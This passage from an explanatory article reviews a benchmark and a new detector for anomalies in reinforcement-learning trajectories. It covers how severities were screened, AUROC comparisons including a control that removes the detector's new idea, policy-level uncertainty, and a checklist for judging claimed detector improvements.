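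### Choosing the severity without the detectors

Researchers can make a new detector look better than it is by trying several anomaly severities and reporting the one that suits it. To prevent this, Mittag and colleagues fixed the severities before they ran any detector. For each anomaly in each environment, they ran one pilot policy at a range of settings and measured how much the anomaly altered the trajectory, for example by the distance between the altered states and the states in the clean run. They then chose five settings that produced about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect they could reach.

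Mittag and colleagues dropped a combination if the effect shrank as the setting rose, if they couldn't find five distinct levels, if the simulation became unstable, or if an action-dependent fault applied too rarely or too often. Of the 54 combinations, 39 passed. Only four anomalies passed in all six environments: noise, readings that drop to zero, the sudden shift and the stuck actuator. The original plan required six such anomalies, but they lowered the minimum to four after seeing the screening results and before they had any detector scores.

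This procedure protects against favouring a detector, but it also selects anomalies whose size is easy to control. Delayed observations and action-dependent dynamics, the hardest anomalies in OOD-RL-Bench, each failed the screening in four of the six environments. On all three robots, the effect of a delay shrank at some higher settings. This may be because a robot repeats its stride, so a delay of one full stride would line the observations up with its movement again. That alignment would explain why such a delay fails the screening, and it would also make the delay difficult to detect.

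### ACTI's lead, and where it came from

On the four shared anomalies, the matched-time AUROCs for nine of the fifteen detectors were:

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.908 | 0.949 |
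| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
| Prediction error of one network | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.821 | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.780 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.788 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
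| Kernel density | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

ACTI had the best average, and its lead was largest on the mildest anomalies, where it reached 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM. It also scored transitions about 127 times faster than PEDM.

A control called ACTI-Forward shows that the idea from physics didn't produce this lead. It leaves out the backward network, scores each transition by $-\log q_f$ alone, and keeps the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also had a slightly better AUPRC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and both differences were statistically significant. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward over ACTI.

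In other experiments at the middle severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040. Using a separate clean mean and spread for each timestep raised it by 0.009, as one would expect, since pooled AUROC falls when clean scores drift. Including the action raised AUROC by 0.010 across all severities.

ACTI's lead over PEDM was 0.041, almost exactly the gain from averaging. The study reports no results for PEDM with the same averaging and calibration, although both could be added to any score in a few lines of code. PEDM might catch up if it had them. Another reason for caution in using PEDM as the baseline to beat is that the plain prediction error of a single network came within 0.006 of it on average.

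Another variant combines the state and action into one vector and computes its Mahalanobis distance. It reached 0.871 on Acrobot, compared with 0.645 for the ordinary version, but did worse on LunarLander (0.683 against 0.753). This variant also had ACTI's averaging and calibration, so the Acrobot result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including the action.

### Twenty episodes or ten policies?

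OOD-RL-Bench computes its uncertainty from 20 episodes of a single policy. Those episodes share the policy's behavior and the detectors fitted to it, so they can't show how the results would change with another policy. Suppose the difference between two detectors varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 from episode to episode and 0.05 from policy to policy. With 200 episodes from one policy, the standard error is 0.007 for a claim about that policy but 0.05 for a claim about policies in general. If the same number of episodes is split evenly across ten policies, the standard error for the general claim falls to 0.017.

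Reinforcement-learning research has long had this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) argues that reporting results from a handful of training runs without their uncertainty makes progress look faster than it is. It recommends reporting confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task. The ACTI study uses a similar procedure, treating each policy as one observation.

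Ten runs may still be too few. *Position* (2024) tested bootstrap intervals in comparisons of learning algorithms and concluded that the intervals are trustworthy only with at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Those comparisons used an agent's return, which can vary enormously between runs, so the number may not apply to a detector's AUROC. Having too few runs matters most for small differences, such as the 0.010 for including the action.

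An early pilot, which used one policy and compared late steps with early ones, had put the same gain at 0.09. In the full study, which used ten policies per environment and compared steps at matched times, the gain was 0.01. Because the number of policies and the timing changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. When Mittag and colleagues repeated the test on clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, again appeared to detect a nonexistent fault. Ensemble disagreement didn't, although it had drifted in OOD-RL-Bench, so the test has to be repeated for every new set of policies and environments.

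### What the four shared anomalies leave out

Three of the four shared anomalies corrupt the observations directly, and the fourth soon moves the agent into unusual states. This suits scores that look only at the current state. On LunarLander, four other anomalies passed the screening, and they give a different impression:

| Anomaly on LunarLander | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | Time-series features | PEDM |
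|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.940 | 0.932 |
| Larger change of state | 0.545 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
| Growing change of state | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.657 | 0.729 |
| Delayed observations | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.733 |

PEDM leads Mahalanobis distance by 0.09 over the four shared anomalies. Over all 15 combinations that passed in only some environments, it leads by 0.15, with a plain average of 0.79 against 0.64. ACTI isn't always ahead there either, since it reached only about 0.68 on LunarLander's delayed observations, less than PEDM.

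Even on the shared anomalies, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance ranges from 0.645 on Acrobot to 0.959 on Humanoid. Acrobot is a two-part pendulum whose observations give each joint's angle as a cosine and a sine. As a joint swings round, these two numbers trace a circle. A Gaussian fitted to that circle has its mean near the centre, where no real observation lies. If both readings drop to zero, the observation moves to the centre and the detector scores it as normal. This probably explains part of the low AUROC. Kernel density beats Mahalanobis distance on Acrobot and LunarLander, which have 6 and 8 numbers per observation, but falls to 0.666 on Humanoid, which has 45, because density estimates need training points close by.

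Both studies fit a single Gaussian to raw states, so their results are weak evidence about the classifier method with the same name. The failure on Acrobot probably comes from how those raw observations are distributed, and the features of a policy network might be distributed quite differently.

Neither study tests softmax or energy scores. This is partly justified because none of the policies outputs action probabilities, but Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours could have been applied to their last hidden layer. Both studies also omit nearest neighbours on recorded transitions, which had matched PEDM on HalfCheetah in earlier work. The studies therefore rank detectors for trajectories but don't show how well classifier scores transfer to trajectories.

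Both papers are preprints by the same three researchers, who built the benchmark and then a detector that ranked first on it. They published their code and a control that counts against their own idea, which is a good reason to trust the comparison but doesn't replace an independent test. DEXTER beat PEDM nearly everywhere in tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, who built DEXTER, while PEDM is slightly ahead here. Their anomalies were correlated noise, which PEDM can hardly detect, so both rankings may be right for the faults tested.

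### A checklist for claimed improvements

- Look up the formula behind each baseline's name and the data it ran on: raw states, transitions, a policy's features or its outputs.
- Check that the normal scores come from the same timesteps as the anomalous ones, and that every detector gets about 0.5 on clean episodes with an invented onset.
- Find out who chose the anomalies and their severities, and whether they had already seen detector results.
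- Read the results for each anomaly separately. At least one should leave single observations looking normal, such as a delay or a change in the effect of an action.
- Ask whether the baselines had the same averaging, calibration, tuning data and number of networks as the new method.
- Look for a control that removes the new idea and keeps everything else.
- Include the cheap rivals: a range check on each reading, the prediction error of one network, and nearest neighbours on transitions.
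- Count the policies, not the episodes, and compare the claimed gain with the variation between policies.
- Compare delays only at equal false-alarm rates per episode.
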